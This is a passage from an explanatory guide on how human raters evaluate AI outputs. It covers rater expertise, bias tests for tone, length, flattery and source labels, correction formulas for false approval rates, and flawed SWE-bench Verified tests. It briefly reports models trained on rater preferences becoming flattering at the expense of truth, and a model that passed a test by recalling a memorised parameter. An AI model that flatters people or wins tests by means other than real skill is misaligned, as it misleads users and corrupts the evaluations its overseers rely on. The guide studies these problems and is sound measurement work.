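### Why credentials are not enough

Evaluators often pick experts by their degrees or job titles. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, repeatable performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers identify experts by credentials or reputation instead. A medical degree is evidence of knowledge, but a rater needs other things too, such as information about the case. A cardiologist who reads a chatbot's advice without seeing the patient's list of medicines can't know whether the advice is dangerous for that patient, and may do no better than a layperson. The specialists in the previous section who overrated AI-generated research ideas also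 lacked information they needed, because nobody had run the experiments yet.

Experts do poorly at some tasks even when they have plenty of time and information. Kahneman and Klein cite a 15-year study in which highly educated specialists made long-term political forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Replacing lay raters with specialists therefore does little to help an evaluator learn how an AI system's policy advice will work out over a decade.

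Credentials are still useful for shortlisting raters. Popov and colleagues required a degree in translation or linguistics, but they also tested candidates by having them correct translations, which involved reading the context and checking facts.

### Raters' working conditions

Raters' accounts suggest that AI companies don't always provide these conditions. Some told The Guardian they had to assess answers on medical matters they weren't qualified to judge, according to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*. One worker complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". SlashGear's writer, who has worked as a rater, also found the deadlines too short for thorough work.

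A rater without medical training can miss a medical error. SlashGear describes a separate Guardian investigation, which found that Google's AI search summaries gave wrong answers about liver function tests that could have led seriously ill people to believe they were well. Such a rater would probably have found the answers clear and plausible. One of the workers the Guardian interviewed encourages friends to ask AI about a subject they know well, because they can spot its mistakes there.

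Well-educated raters can still get questions outside their expertise. A historian with a doctorate, for example, is a layperson on questions about chemotherapy. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about people who rated Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. Workers said that pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", and one described highly educated colleagues who earned less than they were worth.

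Interviews like these don't show how common the problems are. Amazon, whose Mechanical Turk marketplace some of the workers used, replied that workers choose their tasks and can review the details before accepting. But this relies on workers to turn down tasks they can't judge, and they lose income whenever they do. An evaluator can reduce that pressure by letting raters answer "I can't judge this" and paying them the same as for any other answer.

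### A screening list

Finding out how often raters are wrong takes a set of outputs with known answers. A few quicker checks can rule out unsuitable raters beforehand:

| What to check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Raters can see the evidence that would reveal an error | Their ratings hardly change when the evaluator hides the source material |
| They have time to examine it | They typically finish in little more than the time it takes to read the output |
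| They know the subject | They can't explain what is wrong with an output that a specialist has rejected |
| They have learned how earlier judgements turned out, or can check each output directly | They only ever hear whether other raters agreed with them |
| Their experience comes from the same task | Their record is in diagnosis, say, but the evaluator wants forecasts |
| They can decline without losing pay | Nobody ever declines, even on specialist questions |

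## Testing whether style, source or expectation sways the raters

Raters who have the evidence, time and knowledge to judge an output may still score it higher because it sounds confident or because they believe a famous model wrote it. An evaluator can test for this by showing them two versions of an output that differ in one feature. If that feature is irrelevant to what they were asked to judge and the ratings still differ, the raters are biased. For example, customers are biased if they call the warmer version more accurate, but not if they only say they like it better.

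### The matched-version test

Suppose a company pays raters to judge which of two answers to a tax question is more accurate, and suspects that they favour confident answers. It can test them in five steps:

1. Collect answers like those the raters normally judge, and write a more confident version of each.
2. Have someone who won't be rating the answers check that both versions make the same claims.
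3. Remove anything that shows where the answers came from.
4. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which version comes first, so that a habit of picking the first answer doesn't help either version.
5. Give the raters their usual instructions and ask which answer is more accurate.

Imagine that 200 raters each compare one pair, and the confident version wins 120 times, or 60%. Without bias, each version should win about half the time. The 95% confidence interval is

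0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.068

or about 53% to 67%. Since 50% lies outside this range, chance is an unlikely explanation. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If ten raters had judged 20 pairs each, one rater with a strong taste for confidence could have added 20 wins, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula suggests.

A bias of this size can reverse a close ranking. Suppose system A would beat system B in 55% of comparisons if both sounded equally confident. B's odds of winning would be 45 to 55, or 0.82. In the test, the confident version won 60 comparisons for every 40 it lost, so confidence multiplied its odds by 1.5. If B is the more confident system and gets the same advantage, its odds rise to 1.23 and it wins 55% of comparisons, although A is still more accurate.

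Raters who see two versions of the same text side by side may notice what the evaluator changed and correct for it, which they couldn't do in a real evaluation. To avoid this, the evaluator can give each version to a different, randomly chosen group of raters and compare the average scores. This takes more ratings, because differences in strictness between raters no longer cancel out.

### Checking that only the style changed

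Changing the tone of an answer can easily change what it claims. "Training costs are deductible" is a stronger claim than "training costs may be deductible", and if the rule has exceptions, the confident version is wrong and raters are right to mark it down. A fairer test would compare "The deadline is 31 January" with "I hope this helps, but I believe the deadline is 31 January".

The risk is greater when a language model writes the versions. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, a study of crowd workers, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer the same requests in a cautious or an assertive tone. One request was for a recipe for sloe gin, a liqueur made by steeping berries in gin. One model's cautious answer gave no recipe and outlined how to make ordinary gin instead. Its assertive answer gave a recipe, but one that boiled the berries in sugar and water, unlike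 the recipe it gave in its normal tone. A rater would have had a good reason, apart from tone, to prefer the assertive answer to the cautious one.

The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter, made fewer claims that could be wrong, and contained fewer factual errors than answers in the normal tone. Comparing ratings alone would have mixed up the effect of tone with the effect of these differences, so the researchers estimated how many errors each kind of answer really contained and compared the raters' error counts with that estimate.

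### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues had three separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and how complex the language was. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

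This result depends on the researchers' own labels. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing these labels, and concede that they are not strictly unbiased. Because they designed the study to test whether assertiveness misleads people, they may have looked harder for errors in the assertive answers. The evidence would be stronger if the labels came from independent fact-checkers who didn't know the hypothesis.

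Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and complexity correlated with them at 0.53. It isn't clear why assertive answers scored higher. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may sound assertive because they are specific. If raters do reward the tone, training a system on their scores may teach it to sound surer than it should.

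Asking about accuracy separately is only a partial remedy. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores fell most when a model refused to answer and much less when it got its facts wrong, which is a good reason to ask about facts directly. But a bad impression on one criterion can spread to others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

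### Length, formatting and flattery

Long answers often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But the two percentages don't show how often people preferred a wrong answer. The answers also differed in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

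A cleaner test adds or removes only padding. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study of bias in model judges, to check that their rewritten answers were no worse than the originals. A language model padded some answers with empty phrases, trimmed others, and made others sound scholarly or emotional. Six computer science graduate students then compared the rewrites with the originals in 250 pairs that differed in length and 250 that differed in tone, with three students rating each pair. On a scale from 1 (rewrite much worse) to 5 (rewrite much better), where 3 meant equal, overall quality averaged 2.94 for the length pairs and 2.97 for the tone pairs.

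Neither average differed significantly from 3, but that alone doesn't show that the students were unbiased, because a small study can miss a real effect. If the confident version in the invented tax test had won 104 of the 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from 45% to 59%, which is consistent with a sizeable bias. To show that a bias is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter. One test must then rule out a larger difference in favour of the changed version, and a second must rule out a larger difference against it. With a margin of five percentage points on either side of 50%, the tax test would need about 860 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing both if the raters are unbiased.

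Xu and colleagues set their margin at 0.30 points in advance, and the ratings for length and tone passed on all four criteria. A difference of 0.30 points can matter, since in the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, the crowd workers' averages for ten sets of translations spanned only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 6. But the students' average ratings stayed well inside the margin. The one furthest from 3 was 2.94, for length, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.87 to 3.01. The average for length could hide a gain for padded answers and a loss for trimmed ones, but neither could be large, because the students rated the rewrite below the original at most 6.3% of the time on any criterion.

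This is good evidence that padding and tone didn't sway these students when they compared the versions directly. But they had the original next to each rewrite, and several of the questions were about whether the rewrite had kept its content, so they could hardly overlook that they were reading the same answer twice. Someone who sees only the padded answer may still find it more thorough.

Evaluators can test the effect of formatting by running a comparison twice, once with headings, bullet points and bold type and once in plain text. If the ranking of the systems changes by more than chance would explain, formatting has influenced it. That influence may be legitimate, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Evaluators should therefore have raters score ease of use and accuracy separately, and check whether formatting raises the accuracy scores too. Tables and code need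 their layout, so outputs that contain them should be left out of the plain-text version.

Flattery can take the form of praise or agreement. An evaluator can easily test the effect of praise by adding a compliment to the start of an answer. Testing agreement is harder, because an answer that agrees with the user makes different claims from one that disagrees, but the evaluator can keep the answer the same and change the user's opinion instead. For example, a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In one conversation she says she has always thought so, and in the other she says she has always thought it was a myth. The answer in both is that it doesn't. If raters score the answer as more accurate in the second conversation, they are rewarding agreement.

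There is indirect evidence that raters sometimes favor flattery over truth. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that a model trained to satisfy people's preferences can become more flattering at the expense of the truth.

### Expectations about a model

People may also judge a system by what they have heard about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use a chatbot for three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, a third of them read a page that described the model accurately, a third read that they would be using a better model from the same family, and a third read that they would be using a worse one. For example, some of those who used GPT-3.5 believed it was GPT-5.

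In a study by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read an exaggerated description of a chatbot rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for people who had read an understated description. This difference shows only that people believed what they had read. The gap narrowed after they completed the three tasks, but it did not close. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people had actually used and did not differ significantly with the description.

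The remaining gap is more striking because two-thirds of the people with an exaggerated description were using the weakest model in the family, and two-thirds of those with an understated description were using the strongest. If ratings had followed quality alone, the second group should have ended up with higher ratings. But the main analysis reports a significance test only for the gap before use, so it is uncertain how much of the later gap is due to chance.

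Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of a participant's work didn't predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell, but their sense of whether the model had met their expectations did. Quality may have failed to predict opinions partly because it was hard to measure. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. Random error in a measurement makes any real relationship look weaker, so good work may do more to improve users' opinions than the study suggests.

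The experiment doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations "at least as much as the model itself". The participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, and none of them compared two answers. Chatbot Arena, the paper's example of a leaderboard, shows visitors two anonymous answers and reveals the models' names only after they have voted, so voters who don't know which model wrote which answer can't favour the more famous one.

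Reputation can still sway votes if voters recognise a model by its style, as the experts in OpenAI's GDPval test may have done. Suppose two models are equally good, and voters recognise them in one comparison out of ten and always choose the more famous one. That model wins all of these comparisons and half of the others, so it gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the votes. To estimate the real effect, a leaderboard's operators could ask voters to guess the models before revealing them, then compare the votes of people who guessed correctly with everyone else's.

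Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much hiding the names helps. Their findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and in-product ratings, where users know what they are rating.

### Labels that name the source

Source labels are the easiest feature to test, because the evaluator can change the label and leave the text untouched. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy. In one of these, the commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no label. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

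| Label | Rated logic of comments with a fallacy (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about 3.8 whatever the label. People who saw no label therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than faulty ones, but people who thought a human had written the comments rated sound ones only half a point higher. The second group was just as confident in its ratings. Participants who saw either of the first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average than the others, which suggests that they read less critically.

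People placed extra trust in comments labelled as human-written, but only when the reasoning was bad. They rated comments labelled as AI-written about the same as unlabelled ones. An evaluator who tested the labels only on good comments would have missed the bias. A matched-version test should therefore include flawed outputs as well as good ones, whether it varies the source label, tone or length.

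An AI label can also make people less critical. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The materials showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 for half of them and 2 for the others.

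When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague missed the fair grade by 1.38 points on average, and those who thought it came from an AI missed it by 1.58. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the interval for that estimate runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the first one. Under both labels, the teachers stayed too close to the grade they were shown.

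Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers let the AI's harsh grade stand because it seemed competent. This explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the grade was harsh or generous. They also answered the questions about competence after choosing their own grade, and that choice may have influenced their answers.

Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge a text that the named source had supposedly written, while the Greek teachers reviewed a grade that the source had supposedly given. Other research has also produced mixed results. According to Nahar and colleagues, people often mark down writing and news stories when they think AI was involved, but they rely on AI more than on people for some decisions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that raters are prejudiced against AI and add a few points to its scores to compensate.

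Some labels may have no effect on human raters. In a second set of comparisons, Xu and colleagues added notes or citation marks to answers without changing their wording. Some notes gave earlier reviewers' opinions of the answer, while others described its author or said whether anyone had revised it. Three graduate students compared 250 pairs for each of the four kinds of addition, and every average was between 2.96 and 3.04, again within the margin. One of the model judges, Llama 3.1 8B, was much more sensitive, and its average score fell by 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10 when a note said that most reviewers had disliked the answer.

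Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model judge overreacts to the notes, since competent people don't change their ratings. But the students had an obvious reason to call the answers equal, because they could see that both had the same text. The participants who trusted faulty comments by supposed humans had no second copy to compare. Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling answers with the name of a strong or weak model, but only on model judges. Their results are a reason not to assume that every surface feature misleads human raters, but they don't show that raters who see one answer at a time would ignore the same notes.

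### Choosing which features to test

An evaluator who wants to rank two systems can skip any feature in which their outputs don't differ, because it can't favour either one. The evaluator can start by comparing the outputs for length, hedging phrases and the use of lists. If one system typically writes 400 words and the other 150, a taste for long answers could decide the ranking, so length is worth testing. It will probably matter little if both write about 200 words. Where raters approve or reject single outputs, the evaluator should start with features that could hide serious errors, such as a confident tone.

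Testing many features also produces false alarms. If ten features have no effect and the tests are independent, the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance that at least one feature will appear to matter. The evaluator should repeat the test behind any surprising result with new outputs before acting on it.

The raters in the test have to come from the group that will do the real work. Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label increased errors among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but found no clear effect among older teachers or those with only a bachelor's degree. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they show why an average for all teachers may not describe a particular team. It would be even riskier to assume that crowd workers who rate one answer at a time will behave like graduate students who compare two.

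Once a test reveals a bias, the evaluator can sometimes remove the feature that causes it, by hiding labels or converting all outputs to plain text. Tone is harder to remove, because rewriting the outputs could change their content. The evaluator can instead ask raters to check each claim against a source before scoring, then repeat the matched-version test to see whether they still prefer the confident version.

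## Measuring raters against known answers

Raters who know their subject and ignore tone, length and labels can still approve too many wrong outputs. An evaluator can measure this by establishing which outputs in a sample are correct, giving the whole sample to the raters and counting their mistakes.

### Building the test set

Suppose a company wants its staff to approve or reject the answers that two chatbots give to tax questions. It takes a random sample of answers from each chatbot, and tax specialists determine which are correct. The test has to include both chatbots because they may make different kinds of mistakes, and the staff may be good at catching only one kind.

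The company has to pick the answers for the specialists to examine without looking at its staff's verdicts. If the specialists examine only answers that the staff rejected, the company will learn how many of those rejections were mistaken, but not how many wrong answers the staff accepted.

If a chatbot gets one in twenty answers wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten wrong answers, which is too few to learn much from. The company can keep sampling until it has more, or write errors into correct answers. Invented errors are cheaper but often easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the staff approve 65% of answers with a subtle error, such as an allowance that ended last year, and none with an obvious one, such as a tax rate of 400%. If the chatbot's real errors are all subtle but half the wrong answers in the test contain obvious errors, the staff will approve only 32.5% of the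 wrong answers in the test, and the company will think they miss half as many of the chatbot's mistakes as they really do.

Attention checks are easier still. A typical one tells raters to choose 4 for a certain question. Another, used by Hosking and colleagues, shows them an answer to a different request. These checks identify raters who probably aren't reading, but they don't test knowledge of a subject such as tax.

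How the evaluator establishes the right answers depends on the task. Programmers can run code against tests, and a checker can compare each claim in a summary with the source document. Where neither is possible, several experts can review each output independently, taking hours instead of minutes, and then settle their disagreements. They will probably still disagree on some outputs. The evaluator can leave these out but should report how many there were, because the remaining outputs are likely to be easier to judge than those in real work.

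It is best to mix the test outputs into ordinary work so that raters don't know when someone is testing them. The proportion of wrong answers also matters, because raters who find an error in every second answer may become more suspicious than they would be in a normal week, when one answer in twenty is wrong.

### True and false approval rates

The true approval rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. The false approval rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs they approve. If the staff approve 90 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones, t is 0.90 and f is 0.40. The same calculation as in the matched-version test gives a 95% confidence interval for f of about 30% to 50%. If they had approved 4 of 10 wrong answers instead, the interval would be roughly 10% to 70%. Both intervals are too narrow if a few people do all the rating.

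A rater's overall accuracy can be misleading. When 95% of answers are correct, someone who approves everything without reading is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones is right only 90% of the time, even though the first rater catches no errors.

The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the chatbot is right, as well as on the two rates. With t at 0.90 and f at 0.40, about 2% of approved answers are wrong if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, but 16% if it is right 70% of the time. Staff who can check a strong system well enough may therefore not be accurate enough to check a weak one.

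Evaluators can test comparisons the same way, using pairs for which they know the better output. Here, t is how often raters choose system A's output when it is better, and f is how often they choose it when system B's is better.

### Correcting the approval rate

Once the evaluator knows t and f, it is possible to estimate how many outputs are really correct from how many the raters approve. Let q be the share of correct outputs and a the share that raters approve. Raters approve a fraction t of the correct outputs and a fraction f of the rest, so

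a = q·t + (1 − q)·f

Subtracting f from both sides gives a − f = q(t − f), and therefore

q = (a − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, but the algebra is the same for human raters.

An uncorrected approval rate can overstate the share of correct outputs when most outputs are wrong, because raters have many chances to approve one by mistake. It can understate that share when nearly all outputs are correct, because raters have many chances to reject one by mistake. In an example from Lee and colleagues, raters approve 90% of correct outputs (t = 0.90) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.30). The approval rate is then too high if fewer than 75% of outputs are correct and too low if more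 than 75% are.

Even a small false approval rate matters when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. The model recognised an estimated 87.1% of real matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of other pairs. With these rates, the formula reduces an observed match rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged.

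The test set doesn't need the same proportion of wrong outputs as real use, because the evaluator calculates t only from correct outputs and f only from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportions differ, provided t and f stay the same, so an evaluator can reuse the two rates for later batches from the same system. A new version needs a new test because it may make different mistakes, especially if developers trained it on human feedback, which can raise f.

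The rates can also vary within one system's outputs. If raters are more likely to approve a wrong answer when its tone is confident, f will change whenever the share of confident answers changes. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for each type of answer, correcting each type's result, and averaging the corrected results, weighted by each type's share of the outputs.

### How false approvals can reverse a ranking

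Consider two invented systems. A gives correct answers 70% of the time and B 65% of the time. Raters approve 90% of correct answers from either system, but B's mistakes are more convincing, so they approve 65% of its wrong answers and only 40% of A's. The approval rates are

A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

B: 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.8125

B appears to be better by more than six points, although it is worse by five. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the evaluator surer of the wrong ranking. Correcting each system's result with its own false approval rate gives the right one, but correcting both with a pooled rate of 0.525, the average of 0.40 and 0.65, does not:

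| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 70% | 65% |
| Approved by raters | 75% | 81.25% |
| Corrected with each system's own f | 70% | 65% |
| Corrected with the pooled f | 60% | 76.7% |

The pooled correction makes things worse, because B's false lead grows from about 6 points to about 17. This isn't a coincidence. If the evaluator uses the same t and f for both systems, the corrected difference is

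(a_A − a_B) / (t − f)

As long as t is larger than f, this divides the observed difference by a positive number smaller than 1, so the difference grows and the system that was ahead stays ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal with real data and a model judge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge approved 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Correcting both approval rates with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points.

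In this case, the main difference was in the true approval rate. The judge approved about 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. An evaluator therefore has to measure both rates for each system.

When two systems are almost equally accurate, a small difference in their rates can make one falsely appear more accurate, even if that difference isn't statistically significant. On mathematics questions, Qwen and Gemma were almost equally accurate, and the difference in t − f between them could have been due to chance. Yet using Qwen's rates for both put Gemma 9 points behind, with a confidence interval from 3 to 16 points.

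### When the correction becomes unreliable

The corrections for A and B were exact because the example assumed that the evaluator knew t and f exactly. In practice, both are estimates, and the closer they are to each other, the more an error in either one matters. Suppose a system is correct 65% of the time, t is 0.90, and the evaluator's estimate of f is five points too high:

| Real f | Approval rate | Estimated share correct |
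|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 63% |
| 40% | 72.5% | 61% |
| 65% | 81.25% | 56% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 30% |

When f is 80%, improving the system from 0% to 100% correct would raise its approval rate only from 80% to 90%. Each point of approval therefore represents ten points of correctness, so the correction magnifies every error tenfold. If t and f are equal, raters approve correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the formula would divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction also assumes t is larger than f.

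Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty. With n ordinary ratings, m₁ correct test outputs and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

[a(1 − a)/n + q²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − q)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 ordinary ratings for each of systems A and B, plus 100 correct and 100 wrong test outputs from each. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±11 points for A and ±22 points for B, which has a wider interval because its t and f are closer together. The interval for the difference between the systems is about ±25 points, far too wide to detect A's five-point lead. Narrowing it to ±5 points would require roughly 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong test outputs from each system, even with unlimited ordinary ratings.

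Skipping the ratings would be cheaper. If experts checked a random sample of about 670 outputs from each system, the share they found correct would be as precise as the corrected estimate. The correction is more worthwhile when raters are better. If raters approved 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, q was 70%, and ordinary ratings were plentiful, checking a random sample directly would take about three and a half times as many expert-checked outputs as measuring t and f for the same precision. The correction is also more useful when the evaluator wants to reuse an existing test set on many later batches.

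Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ worked better than separate corrections in the biology comparison. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in an expert-checked random sample and uses the judge's ratings only to adjust that share. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. With separate corrections, the interval ranged from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5, and its interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the real difference.

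Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer. If t is 0.90 and f is 0.40 but raters approve everything in a new batch, the formula gives 120% correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge reported no defects in AI agents' transactions, so the corrected defect rate was zero or below, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. A result below 0% or above 100% can be due to chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the rates from the test no longer apply.

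### Summaries with one false sentence

The people who write the reference answers can also be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines whether human annotators apply the rule that a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Most faithfulness benchmarks contain a single yes or no for each summary, and annotators may say yes when the source supports most of the sentences but not all.

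To test this, Zhang and colleagues split the summaries in four benchmarks into sentences and had five language models judge each sentence as faithful (1) or not (0). They then combined the scores for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, because one false sentence makes it 0, while the mean gives partial credit. A summary with two faithful sentences and one false one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers checked which score correlated better with each benchmark's own labels.

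If annotators followed the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the minimum would match the labels perfectly. But for summaries of three sentences, each with a 90% chance of being faithful, the mean would also correlate with the strict labels at about 0.95. The models' mistakes can easily reverse this small difference, since a single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentences by only a third. The diagnostic therefore works only if the models are accurate enough.

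| Benchmark | Models for which the mean matched the labels better | Highest model error rate at which the diagnostic works |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 17.5% |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 32.2% |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | no limit below 50% |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | no limit below 50% |

To estimate the models' error rates, the researchers labelled the sentences of 100 summaries themselves. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, all below the limits. But the samples were small, and eight of the ten confidence intervals on the two AggreFact benchmarks extended past the limit.

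The pattern is clear on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but neither is good evidence of how annotators think. HaluEval treats existing news summaries as faithful and pairs them with false ones written by ChatGPT, so its labels didn't come from annotators. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge. For two of the five models, AggreFact-Other's labels also correlated better with the maximum, which accepts a summary if even one sentence is faithful, than with the mean. No sensible annotator would use that rule, so the models' mistakes on fragments may explain part of the result.

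The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries a benchmark labeled faithful, and confirmed an error in 61 of them. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, when the source said the team's manager was six games from winning the title. Other errors were less serious, such as a leftover "click here" line from a website, which an annotator might reasonably have ignored. Zhang and colleagues did the review themselves, and it doesn't show whether annotators saw these errors and forgave them or missed them.

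Either way, someone building a test set should have experts label each sentence or claim separately, then apply the strict rule to their labels. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. In two other datasets, Zhang and colleagues found human-approved sentences that contained a small error, such as the wrong number for a city council resolution.

Errors that experts and raters both miss make the raters look better than they are. Suppose a test set contains 100 correct and 100 wrong summaries, and raters approve 90 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The experts miss the errors in 20 of those 40 and label those summaries correct. By the experts' labels, the raters approve 110 of 120 correct summaries and 20 of 80 wrong ones, so their false approval rate appears to be 25% when it is 40%.

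### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Human error can still affect benchmarks that grade answers by running code, because people write the tests and decide whether they are fair. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds only if the new code passes tests the system has not seen. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems to remove unfair ones, with three engineers reviewing each problem. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

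In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they found. The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

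These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are one reason a model might fail. Still, the audit found about 82 flawed problems that three expert reviews per problem had missed, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed.

Tests that reject correct code make good raters look bad. Suppose the tests reject 100 solutions, but 20 of those are correct. An engineer who judges all 100 correctly will approve the 20, so they will appear to have a false approval rate of 20%.

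Flawed tests can also favour one system over another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally skilled model that hadn't been trained on those notes would probably have failed.

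OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. But according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

An evaluator can find many bad reference answers by rechecking those that several good raters dispute. The reviewer who settles each dispute shouldn't know which verdict came from the raters and which from the test set. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the undisputed answers to find errors that both the experts and the raters missed.

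## What agreement shows and how many raters are needed

Many evaluators have no reference answers, so they report how often their raters agree. Measuring agreement only requires a second rating of the same outputs. Agreement shows how much a result depends on who did the rating, but not whether the raters are right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts five of the remaining 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each rater accepts 90 outputs, and two people who accepted 90% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the outputs and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

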